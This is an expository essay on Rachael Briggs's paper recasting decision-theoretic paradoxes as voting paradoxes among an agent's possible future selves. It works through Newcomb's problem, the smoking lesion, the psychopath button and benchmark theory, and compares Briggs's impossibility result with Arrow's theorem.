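# Briggs's "Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes" and the dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theory

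## The rival decision theories and the voting problem

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* is a 2010 paper in the *Philosophical Review* by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who now publishes as Ray or R. A. Briggs. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her choice. Briggs compares three rules for choosing: evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT), and benchmark theory (BT), a newer proposal by Ralph Wedgwood. Each seems to give the wrong answer in some case. Briggs argues that no decision rule does everything we want, because a decision rule can be read as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves, and no voting rule does everything we want. Briggs also argues that in most decisions the future selves all have the same preferences, so every plausible rule picks the same option.

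Briggs presented the paper at a postgraduate conference in Sydney in March 2008. The criticism of benchmark theory was published before the theory itself, because Wedgwood's article only came out in 2013. The draft of Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* already contains a note replying to Briggs. The Philosopher's Annual's *Volume XXX Introduction* lists Briggs's paper among the ten best philosophical articles of 2010.

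### Three ways to score an option

All three rules use options, states, credences and utilities. An option is an act open to the agent. A state is a way the world may be that her act does not cause or prevent. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief that it obtains, a number from 0 to 1. Utility measures how much she values what she would get from an option in a given state.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and her credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying it is worth 6 to her if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected value of each option is the sum of its utilities in the two states, each multiplied by her credence in that state. Carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should take it. Briggs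 calls it a "platitude among decision theorists" that agents should maximize expected value, but the rival theories disagree about what goes into the sum.

Write Cr(K) for her credence in state K, Cr(K given A) for her credence in K on the assumption that she chooses option A, and V(A and K) for the utility of choosing A in K. The sign Σ means "add up over all the states K". The three scores are then:

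EDT(A) = Σ Cr(K given A) × V(A and K)

CDT(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A and K)

BT(A) = Σ Cr(K given A) × (V(A and K) − the average value of the options in K)

On each theory, she should choose the option with the highest score. The theories agree about the umbrella because taking it is no evidence about the weather. Cr(K given A) therefore equals Cr(K), and the EDT and CDT sums are identical. Under BT, she first subtracts the average value of the options in each state, 3 in the rain and 9 in the dry. The resulting scores are +0.2 for carrying the umbrella and −0.2 for leaving it, the same gap of 0.4 as before. The theories can disagree only where choosing an option is evidence about the state.

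Wedgwood built BT from parts of both older theories. He took the conditional credences from EDT, and his argument for them starts with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and someone's evidence may make it nearly certain. But she can't rationally believe it, because it would be false if she did. Wedgwood concludes that belief should be guided by how probable a proposition is on the assumption that one believes it. By analogy, choice should be guided by how probable each state is on the assumption that one makes the choice.

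A causal decision theorist can resist the analogy, because believing the sentence about rain makes it false, whereas choosing an option doesn't affect the state. So perhaps the rain example shows only that we should consider what our beliefs and choices would cause. Wedgwood discusses a similar reading in a note, but rejects it on the technical ground that credences in "if I were to do this, that would be so" need not obey the laws of probability.

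The other half of BT comes from CDT. Wedgwood explains it with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes the trouble with the Ring had not come in his time, and Gandalf answers that people can't choose their time, only how they use it. Wedgwood takes the "time" to be the state. The agent can't influence which state she is in, so her decision should depend only on how her options compare within that state, not on how pleasant the state is.

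We can check which theories satisfy this by adding the same bonus, c, to the value of every option in one state, K. Under CDT, every option's score rises by Cr(K) × c, so the ranking doesn't change. Under EDT, the score of an option A rises by Cr(K given A) × c, so options that are better evidence of K gain more. An option can therefore move up merely because it indicates that the agent is in a pleasant state. Under BT, the bonus also raises the average in K by c, so each option's difference from that average stays the same, and so does the ranking.

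### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case on which the theories differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of the agent. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and the predictor has already filled the boxes when she chooses.

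Let utility be proportional to money, and let the predictor be 99% reliable, so that her credence that the predictor foresaw an option, given that she chooses it, is 0.99.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Average of the two options | 1,000,500 | 500 |

Under EDT, one-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she should take one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing scores higher whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%.

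For CDT, let p be her present credence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing scores 1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing scores 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. Two-boxing scores 1,000 more whatever the value of p, because it pays 1,000 more in each column of the table. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in some, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

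To apply BT, we subtract each state's average, shown in the bottom row, from the payoffs in that state. This leaves two-boxing at +500 and one-boxing at −500 in both states. Since the values don't vary by state, the conditional credences don't affect the final scores, which are also +500 and −500. According to BT, then, she should take both boxes.

CDT gives this answer only if the possibilities are divided into states that the agent's choice does not affect. Suppose she had instead divided them into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. CDT's formula would then give the same scores as EDT: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for two-boxing. This division is illegitimate for CDT because her choice does affect whether the predictor is right: if the opaque box is full, taking it alone makes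 the prediction correct and taking both makes it wrong. Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, describes the proper divisions as made up of "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how outcomes depend causally on the options. "The opaque box is full" is a dependency hypothesis here, since it settles what she would get from either act. EDT needs no such restriction because it gives the same scores however the possibilities are divided.

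Podgorski writes in *Tournament Decision Theory* that laypeople are notoriously split over which answer is right, while most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing. Many of these theorists accept David Lewis's complaint that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which the one-boxer acts to receive good news about a box whose contents she cannot change. One-boxers reply that people who follow their advice generally get the million. Functional decision theory, a later proposal, also favours one-boxing. Under it, the agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or modelled.

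BT scores two-boxing at +500 and one-boxing at −500, but adding an option that nobody would want can reverse this ranking. If the agent can also take neither box and get nothing, the average value is 667,000 when the opaque box is full and about 333 when it is empty. One-boxing then scores about 329,667 and two-boxing only 4,000, so BT recommends one-boxing. The extra zero lowers the average by hundreds of thousands in the full-box state but by very little in the empty-box state, so subtracting the average no longer cancels out how good the full-box state is.

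Wedgwood saw that hopeless options cause this kind of trouble. He observes that an agent could always do something dreadful, such as committing a crime that is certain to end in her arrest, and that the mere availability of such options shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose. He suggests averaging only over the options that deserve to be taken seriously. This excludes any option she is virtually certain never to choose and any dominated option. He credits Briggs and Brian Hedden for the requirement to exclude dominated options. Once "take neither box" is excluded, BT again recommends two-boxing.

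The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* points out a problem with this repair. One-boxing is also dominated, so if we remove dominated options before scoring, only two-boxing remains and Newcomb's problem is settled before BT is applied. EDT's defenders think one-boxing is correct, so excluding it in advance looks a lot like assuming the answer. The simple formula, which averages over all the options, avoids this objection but is open to the one about hopeless options.

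### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Voting theory starts from a different problem, how to combine many rankings into one. Each voter ranks the candidates. The full list of these rankings is called a profile, and a voting rule turns each profile into a ranking for the group.

The obvious rule is to compare the candidates two at a time and put whichever one a majority prefers on top. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that this can go wrong. Three voters and three candidates are enough:

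| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. So x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. Whichever candidate wins, there is another candidate whom two of the three voters prefer.

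It seems much safer to insist only on respecting unanimity. The Pareto condition states that if every voter prefers A to B, A must rank above B. Briggs uses a stronger version, quoted in The Philosopher's Annual, in which A must also rank above B when some voters prefer A and the rest like A at least as well as B. Neither version ranks any of the options in Condorcet's example, because the voters disagree about every pair.

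Kenneth Arrow, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, stopped examining voting rules one by one and asked which conditions any rule at all could meet together. Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, gives the upshot: with two or more individuals and three or more alternatives, no method of combining preferences satisfies five plausible-looking conditions. For a finite number of voters, the conditions are these:

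- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings. (A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of candidates, allowing ties, and transitive if A is at least as high as C whenever A is at least as high as B and B at least as high as C.)
- Ordering: the group's ranking must itself be complete and transitive.
- The Pareto condition, in its weaker form: if every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
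- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how the individual voters rank A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preference for one candidate over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever the other voters think.

Any four of these conditions are easy enough to satisfy together. Pairwise majority voting violates only the ordering condition, as Condorcet's voters show. Making one voter a dictator satisfies all but the last.

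The independence condition is the least obvious, and the Borda count shows what it forbids. With three candidates, it gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third. If three voters rank the candidates x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x, then x has 6 points, y has 7 and z has 2, so y wins. If the last two voters then move z to last place, x has 8 points and y still has 7, so x wins. The group's ranking of x and y has reversed, although no voter has changed her ranking of those two.

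Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns changes in how voters rank a fixed list of candidates. Decision theorists use the same name for a different principle, that adding an option should not reverse the ranking of existing options. Benchmark theory (BT) violates the decision theorists' principle when "take neither box" is added to Newcomb's problem.

Arrow's theorem needs at least three candidates. With only two, there can be no cycle. Kenneth May proved in 1952, as List explains, that majority voting is then the only rule that works for every profile of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively when voters change their votes.

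The theorem also depends on the limited information in a ranking, which shows that a voter prefers x to y but not by how much, and gives no way to weigh one voter's gain against another's loss. Arrow thought comparing utilities between people was meaningless. Amartya Sen disagreed about at least some uses of the theorem, and argued that a planner who is judging how well off people would be may be entitled to such comparisons. If she is, she can rank the alternatives by adding up everyone's utility for each one. The resulting ranking has no cycles, respects unanimity, and isn't dictated by any one person.

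## Test cases read as votes among future selves

In Briggs's analogy, an agent's possible future selves are the voters and her options are the candidates. There is one future self for each option, the person the agent would be just after choosing it. This self has the agent's current desires, but she knows which option she chose and has updated her credences about the states to match. She can use these credences to value every option, including the ones she turned down.

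The idea builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's advice to choose for the person you expect to be once you have chosen. In an online discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one reader objected that this is terrible advice about taking methamphetamine, for example. Another replied that Briggs is concerned with choices that change what the agent believes, whereas methamphetamine changes what she wants by making her want more of it.

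Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 99% reliable. After one-boxing, the agent would be 99% sure that the opaque box was full. After two-boxing, she would be 99% sure that it was empty. Her two future selves would value the options like this:

| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Self who one-boxes | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Self who two-boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

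This table is the profile for the decision. Both selves think two-boxing is better by 1,000, and they disagree only about how well off they are.

### The three rules as voting rules

Write V_A(B) for the value that the self who chose A puts on option B:

V_A(B) = Σ Cr(K given A) × V(B and K)

EDT's score for an option A is V_A(A), the value that the self who chose A puts on A. Each voter scores only her own option, and the option with the highest score wins. In Newcomb's problem, EDT compares the 990,000 in the top left of the table with the 11,000 in the bottom right.

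CDT uses the whole table. By the law of total probability, the agent's present credence in a state is an average of the credences she would have after each choice, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to make that choice:

Cr(K) = Σ Cr(A) × Cr(K given A), adding up over the options A

If we put this into CDT's formula and collect the terms for each future self, we get:

CDT(B) = Σ Cr(A) × V_A(B), again adding up over the options A

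So CDT averages the marks the selves give each option, weighting each self's marks by how likely the agent thinks she is to become that self. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, one-boxing scores (990,000 + 10,000) / 2 = 500,000 and two-boxing scores (991,000 + 11,000) / 2 = 501,000.

Under BT, each self again scores only her own option, but subtracts the average of the values she assigns to all the options. The self who one-boxes gives her choice 990,000 − 990,500 = −500, and the self who two-boxes gives hers 11,000 − 10,500 = +500.

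### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion. In the version in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both, and that smoking itself does no harm. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer.

We can give Susan the same utilities as the agent in Newcomb's problem. Let avoiding cancer be worth 1,000,000 to her and smoking be worth 1,000, and suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If abstaining would make her 99% sure that she doesn't have the lesion, and smoking would make her 99% sure that she does, her future selves value the options as follows:

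| | Value of abstaining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Self who abstains | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Self who smokes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Both selves prefer smoking, but EDT recommends abstaining because it gives abstaining an expected value of 990,000 and smoking only 11,000. EDT therefore violates the Pareto condition. CDT can't violate it, because if every self gives smoking a higher mark than abstaining, so does any weighted average of their marks. BT also recommends smoking here, scoring it +500 and abstaining −500.

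The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so any rule that depends only on the profile must treat the two cases alike, recommending either one-boxing and abstaining or two-boxing and smoking. This is awkward for one-boxers, because far more people think that Susan should smoke than think that one should take both boxes. *Tournament Decision Theory* describes intuitions about such medical cases as "unequivocally in favor of CDT". Someone who wants to one-box and smoke needs to find a relevant difference outside the profile, perhaps in how the correlation comes about. EDT's defenders can also use the tickle defence, on which Susan's awareness of her craving already gives her all the evidence about the lesion that smoking would.

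### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published a set of counterexamples to CDT in 2007. The best known, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to him, is the psychopath button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would rather live with them than die. He is almost certain that he isn't a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

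Let refraining be worth 0. Pressing is worth +10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would rise to 0.9 if he pressed. His credence that he will press is also 0.01. CDT uses his present credence that he is a psychopath and values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it recommends pressing. Most people who consider the case think this is a serious mistake.

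| | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Self who presses | −89 | 0 |
| Self who refrains | about +9.9 | 0 |

Here each future self votes against the option he chose. The self who presses thinks he has probably just killed himself, and the self who refrains is nearly certain he could have pressed safely. CDT sides with the self who refrains, and so recommends pressing, because Paul is 99% sure he will refrain, which gives that self 99 times as much weight as the other. If his credence in pressing were above 10%, with the conditional credences unchanged, CDT would recommend refraining, so it recommends pressing only if he is fairly sure he won't press.

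EDT compares −89 with 0 and recommends refraining. BT agrees, with scores of −44.5 for pressing and about −4.9 for refraining.

The same problem arises in cases without psychopaths. In what *Tournament Decision Theory* calls Asymmetric Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and if you have to die, you would much rather die in Aleppo, among friends. Whichever city you choose, you will then think the other would have been safer. Staying seems clearly better, but with the paper's payoffs, CDT permits it only if your credence that you will stay is 55% or less.

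One possible repair is to require a choice to be "ratifiable", meaning that the agent would still think it at least as good as the alternatives after making it. In voting terms, an option is ratifiable if its own future self ranks no other option above it. Wedgwood points out that neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, so the requirement would imply that Paul has no rational choice. Yet it seems obvious that he can rationally leave the button alone.

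James Joyce defends CDT differently. As Paul starts to favour pressing, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. As he swings back towards refraining, pressing looks better again. With the numbers above, he settles at a 10% credence that he will press, where CDT values both options at 0. MacAskill replies that this is still wrong, because pressing seems to be a mistake rather than one of two equally good options. He also imagines a button wired to Paul's brain that works as soon as Paul starts to form the intention to press. Paul then has no time to settle, but our view of what he should intend doesn't change.

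Some philosophers don't accept the case against CDT. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* endorses CDT's answers in these cases. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, then Egan's don't either. The profiles give some reason to doubt this. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can maintain that taking one box would have been worse, and both future selves agree with her. Paul can't say anything similar if he presses, because the self who presses thinks that he should have refrained. One can consistently dismiss the Newcomb objection to CDT and still find Egan's persuasive.

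### Where benchmark theory goes wrong

BT gives the popular answers about the lesion and the button, but with three options it can recommend something that every future self thinks is worse than an available alternative. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes an agent who can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her duplicate in another room has the same options, and she is confident that they will choose alike. Her payoff depends on both choices. If we treat her confidence as certainty, the values in dollars are:

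| | Red | Green | Neither | Average | BT's score for this self's own option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self who presses red | 5 | 55 | 60 | 40 | −35 |
| Self who presses green | 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Self who presses neither | 200 | 40 | 60 | 100 | −40 |

Green has the highest score, so BT recommends pressing it. But pressing neither button pays $60 whatever the duplicate does, while green always pays less, and the agent expects it to pay her nothing. All three selves prefer pressing neither button to pressing green, so BT violates the Pareto condition too. Pressing neither gets a low score because the self who does it believes that red would have paid $200. That belief raises the average to which BT compares her $60.

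Wedgwood's repair, which removes dominated options before taking the averages, rules out green. He argues that this isn't ad hoc, because a dominated option loses any head-to-head comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever we set the benchmark and whatever the probabilities, as long as none is zero. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* asks why we may exclude an option beforehand if BT's own principles would rank it first. Wedgwood's argument doesn't fully answer this. It shows that green would lose to the option "neither" if those were the only two options, but the agent has three.

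The repaired theory also gives this agent a surprising recommendation. With green gone, red scores −27.5 and neither scores −70, so she should press red and expect $5 when she could have had a guaranteed $60. Wedgwood might accept this result. In a simpler case he discusses, the agent chooses between two boxes and expects to find $100 if she takes the left one and $500 if she takes the right one. He prefers the left box, because someone who takes the right one will believe that she has missed $1,000 in the left. But he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

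*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* reports a further objection from Briggs. We can add a state with negligible probability in which the bad option is the best. In the button case, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that makes green pay $61 and the other two options $60. Green is no longer dominated, so the repair doesn't remove it. The scores hardly change, and BT recommends green again. But a one-in-a-million chance of an extra dollar seems too small to make green the rational choice.

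Wedgwood's rule also excludes weakly dominated options, which are never better than some alternative but are sometimes just as good. This fits badly with game theory. Suppose two players each choose X or Y, and each wins a prize only if both choose X. Y is weakly dominated, but both choosing Y is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could do better by switching alone. A player who is certain that the other will choose Y gets nothing either way, so it isn't clear why choosing Y would be irrational for her. Wedgwood could restrict the rule to options that are worse in every state, but Briggs's unlikely state would get around that version too.

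Even BT's success with the psychopath button depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* raises the value of safely killing all psychopaths from 10 to 100 and sets the value of pressing as a psychopath at −90. If Paul's choice is conclusive evidence about whether he is a psychopath, pressing now scores −45 and refraining −50, so BT recommends pressing. But if pressing was wrong because it was virtually certain to kill him, a better outcome for non-psychopaths shouldn't make it right.

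### How far to trust the verdicts

So far the argument against each theory has relied on intuitions about particular cases. MacAskill found that his own intuitions reversed when he changed the stakes.

In MacAskill's revised smoking case, the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying after hours of agony. Smoking still causes neither the lesion nor the death. Susan will be 35 tomorrow and has only a slight, whimsical wish for a cigarette. MacAskill thinks it very clear that she shouldn't smoke, although CDT still recommends it. In his revised button case, it is 1890 and Paul has a few hours to live. There are only two psychopaths, one of whom is the infant Hitler, and Paul may be the other. Paul very mildly prefers living out his last hours to preventing Hitler's crimes. MacAskill now thinks Paul should press the button.

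MacAskill's explanation is that we hedge because we aren't certain which decision theory is right. Suppose someone has some credence in EDT and the rest in CDT. She can multiply each theory's score for an option by her credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill puts the two theories' scores on a common scale by using the many ordinary decisions in which they agree. She will then follow even a theory she thinks is probably false if it scores the options far enough apart.

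He estimates these stakes by comparing how much a wrong choice loses by EDT's standards with how much it loses by CDT's. Given his own attitude to money, the ratio in Newcomb's problem is about 99 to 1. He puts it at about 10 to 1 for the original smoking lesion, because he imagines Susan accepting up to a 10% chance of moving into the high-risk group for cancer in order to smoke. He puts it above 99 to 1 for the psychopath button, since he wouldn't take even a 1% risk of death to kill all psychopaths. Someone with a 5% credence in EDT would follow it whenever the ratio was above 19 to 1, so she would take one box, smoke and not press the button.

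This explanation is neat, but it depends on MacAskill's estimates. With the utilities used above for the button, pressing loses 89 according to EDT and refraining loses 8.9 according to CDT, a ratio of only 10 to 1. His ratio for the smoking lesion is the same, so hedging would not explain why we favour CDT in one case and EDT in the other. His explanation works only if Paul cares much less about killing psychopaths, compared with staying alive, than those utilities imply.

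A simpler explanation is that we don't fully believe the stories. Perhaps we can't help suspecting that the cigarette might cause the fire, in which case even CDT would advise against it. MacAskill answers that his intuitions about similar high-stakes versions of Newcomb's problem stay the same when he replaces a trivial prize, a stick of gum, with the lives of ten thousand children. But he is reporting only his own intuitions, and some causal decision theorists told him that they would still recommend smoking in the revised case. He suspects that their theory has influenced their judgement.

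Moral feelings may also interfere with our judgments about test cases. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a selfish citizen deciding whether to vote in a referendum. EDT recommends voting, and this may seem sensible partly because most of us already think voting is the decent thing to do. In a second voting example, EDT recommends staying at home, and there its reasoning "seems bizarre".

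MacAskill's revised smoking case is also a problem for the Pareto condition. In it, the lesion is far worse, but both of Susan's future selves would still slightly prefer to have smoked, since neither thinks the cigarette makes any difference to the fire. If she shouldn't smoke, as seems clear to MacAskill, then it is sometimes right to choose an option that every future self thinks is worse. Someone who accepts the Pareto condition has to reject his verdict.

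## The impossibility argument and its limits

Each counterexample so far counts against one theory. Briggs's theorem applies to every rule that scores options. Any such rule will go wrong in some case, because it can't satisfy both of two conditions that seem reasonable for every rule. Podgorski restates these conditions in *Tournament Decision Theory*. In what follows, the A-self is the self who chooses option A, and so on for the other options, and a rule gives each option an overall score.

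- The Pareto condition, in Briggs's stronger version: A scores higher than B if every future self values A at least as highly and at least one values it more highly.
- Self-sovereignty: take two decision problems that both include A and B. If the A-self values every option the same in both problems, and so does the B-self, then A scores higher than B in one problem exactly when it does in the other.

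Self-sovereignty means that only the A-self and the B-self have a say in how A compares with B. We can see its appeal by adding an option to Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the case in which Death has predicted which city you will be in. You can now also go to Babylon, where Death's more sadistic brother will torture and kill you. If Death predicts that you will go there, he leaves you to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo. With the payoffs in *Tournament Decision Theory* and a practically infallible Death, the profile is:

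| | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo-self | 100 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Damascus-self | 1,100 | 0 | −500 |
| Babylon-self | 100 | 1,000 | −500 |

Suppose a rule adds up the marks each option receives. Without Babylon, Aleppo beats Damascus by 1,200 to 1,000, which is the intuitive answer. Adding Babylon makes Damascus win by 2,000 to 1,300. The Babylon-self thinks Death is in Aleppo, so she favours Damascus, and her vote changes the result. Self-sovereignty rules this out, since it seems absurd for your choice between the other two cities to depend on the beliefs you would have after choosing Babylon, which nobody would do.

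### The proof

*Tournament Decision Theory* reports Briggs's result without a proof, but we can reconstruct one from a single decision with three options. As an illustration, suppose that a perfect predictor has foreseen A, B or C. Option A pays 2, 3 or 1 in those three states, B pays 1, 2 or 3, and C pays 3, 1 or 2. Each self is certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so the profile is:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
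|---|---|---|---|
| A-self | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B-self | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C-self | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the original decision, the A-self and the B-self prefer A to B, but the C-self prefers B to A. A second decision has the same first two rows, but its C-self values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. All three selves in the second decision prefer A to B, so by the Pareto condition A must score higher than B. Since the A-self and the B-self are the same in both decisions, self-sovereignty requires A to score higher than B in the original decision too.

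The other two pairs work the same way. The B-self and the C-self both prefer B to C, so we can change the A-self's row until she agrees, apply the Pareto condition, and carry the result back to the original decision. B must therefore score higher than C. The C-self and the A-self both prefer C to A, so C must score higher than A. But A must also score higher than B, and this cycle is impossible if scores are numbers, so no rule can satisfy both conditions.

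EDT gives every option in the table a score of 2. BT gives every option 0, because each self's average is also 2. Both rules satisfy self-sovereignty, since an option's score depends only on the row for its own self. But they violate the Pareto condition in the second decision, because they score A and B equally even though A yields exactly 1 more than B whatever the predictor foresaw.

CDT satisfies the Pareto condition as long as the agent gives every option some chance of being chosen, but it violates self-sovereignty. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that she will choose C and 0.25 each for A and B. CDT scores A at 1.75 and B at 2.25. In the second decision, with the same credences, it scores A at 2.75 and B at 1.75. The ranking of A and B reverses, although only the C-self has changed.

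The circle can arise even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it is right with probability r, and its errors are split evenly between the other two options. The A-self and the B-self then each prefer A to B by (3r − 1)/2, and the margins for the other two pairs are the same. The circle therefore appears whenever r is greater than 1/3, the predictor's chance of being right by guessing. In most decisions, though, the payoffs are less finely balanced, and a weak correlation wouldn't change any self's ranking.

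### How close this is to Arrow's theorem

The profile above has the same structure as the preferences of Condorcet's three voters. Like Arrow's theorem, Briggs's needs at least three candidates, a ranking without cycles, and the assumption that any pattern of preferences can arise. But to compare A with B, Arrow's independence condition allows a rule to use every voter's preferences between those two options only, whereas Briggs's self-sovereignty condition allows it to use only the A-self's and B-self's preferences, but over every option.

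Neither condition implies the other. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's condition but violates self-sovereignty, because the C-self gets a vote between A and B. BT satisfies self-sovereignty but violates Arrow's condition, because the A-self's opinion of C affects the average that BT subtracts from A. Replacing Arrow's voters with future selves is therefore not enough to derive Briggs's theorem, which is better described as an analogue of Arrow's than as a corollary. The theorem also doesn't need a separate ban on dictators, because if the A-self were a dictator, she would decide between B and C, which self-sovereignty already forbids.

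Amartya Sen's "impossibility of a Paretian liberal" may be a closer relative. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* describes it as a conflict between the Pareto criterion and a minimal degree of liberalism. Sen's liberalism lets each person decide some private matter, such as the colour of her bedroom walls. Self-sovereignty similarly leaves the comparison of two options to the two selves who would choose them.

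*Tournament Decision Theory* proves a related theorem from a stricter condition, under which the comparison of A with B may depend on only four numbers, the values that the A-self and the B-self each put on A and B. Suppose the A-self and the C-self both value A and C at p. Then all four numbers for that pair are p, so nothing distinguishes A from C and they must tie. It follows that A compares with B exactly as C does. This must hold however differently the B-self values A and C, and however differently the A-self and the C-self value B, so the rule can use only the value that each self puts on her own option.

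That value is the option's EDT score, so EDT is the only reasonable rule of this kind left. Briggs's theorem covers more rules, because self-sovereignty lets the A-self's opinion of C count and so doesn't exclude BT.

### Cardinal values and changed desires

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report only rankings. In an online discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one reader suggested that Briggs's paradox might disappear once we know how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Another replied that the argument applies to any theory that ends by ranking the options, even if it uses numerical values to do so. The proof supports the reply, because self-sovereignty lets a rule use every number in the A-self's and B-self's rows and the contradiction still follows.

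Numerical values still help, because adding up the numbers the selves assign to each option satisfies the Pareto condition and never produces a cycle. It also avoids Arrow's worry about comparing utilities between people, because the selves all have the same desires. In Arrow's setting, adding is a good way to avoid the impossibility result, since the totals for A and B depend only on how the voters value A and B. But the totals depend on how all the voters value them, which self-sovereignty forbids, so knowing the strength of preferences gives us an attractive rule only if we give up that condition.

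The reader who cited methamphetamine as an objection to choosing for the person you expect to become also mentioned wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. The same reply applies, since only the agent's beliefs are supposed to change. If she doesn't now want to spend her life wired to an electrode, the self who chooses the electrode doesn't want it either.

The objector accepted this, but called the smoking lesion "pretty much the credence-changing equivalent of doing meth". This seems a fair complaint about EDT, because under EDT an option can win by giving the agent optimistic beliefs. It doesn't work against the Pareto condition, because the self who abstains is optimistic about her lungs but still thinks smoking would have been better.

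Some choices change what we want. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, discusses emigrating and adopting a child, and proposes that someone facing such a choice should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. Wireheading would be a serious test for such a theory, which must also specify how to weigh one self's values against another's. Even for a choice that changes what we want, Briggs's two conditions wouldn't imply that one should take the drug. The self who takes it would prefer taking it and the self who refuses would prefer refusing, so the Pareto condition wouldn't apply.

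The objector also complained that the argument can't distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", a theory that always picks the worst option. The reply was that Briggs offers necessary conditions for an adequate theory and shows that no theory meets them all, so we shouldn't expect the conditions to rank the theories that fail. This concedes too much. The conditions do separate the two theories, because evil-CDT, unlike CDT, chooses options that every self thinks are worse than some alternative.

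### Which condition to give up

One-boxers have already given up the Pareto condition, since both future selves in Newcomb's problem prefer two-boxing. The theorem therefore raises no new problem for them. They can keep self-sovereignty, and MacAskill's case of the smoker who may burst into flames gives them some support. The theorem is more troubling for two-boxers who want both to appeal to the future selves' agreement and to avoid CDT's problems.

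These two-boxers have to give up either self-sovereignty or the demand for a single score. CDT violates self-sovereignty, and the psychopath button shows one drawback of doing so. With the utilities used earlier, each of Paul's two selves assigns the options the same values whether his credence that he will press is 1% or 20%. Yet under CDT he should press at 1% and refrain at 20%. The switch violates the condition, even with only two options, because the only change is in how likely Paul thinks he is to become each self.

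We could count every self equally instead of weighting them by credence. Paul would then refrain, since the two selves' marks for pressing add up to about −79, but the Babylon-self would again have as much influence as the others. CDT largely avoids that problem, because an agent who is almost certain not to go to Babylon gives the Babylon-self almost no weight. But weighting by credence leads to trouble with the button, so it is hard to give up self-sovereignty without running into trouble in one of the two cases.

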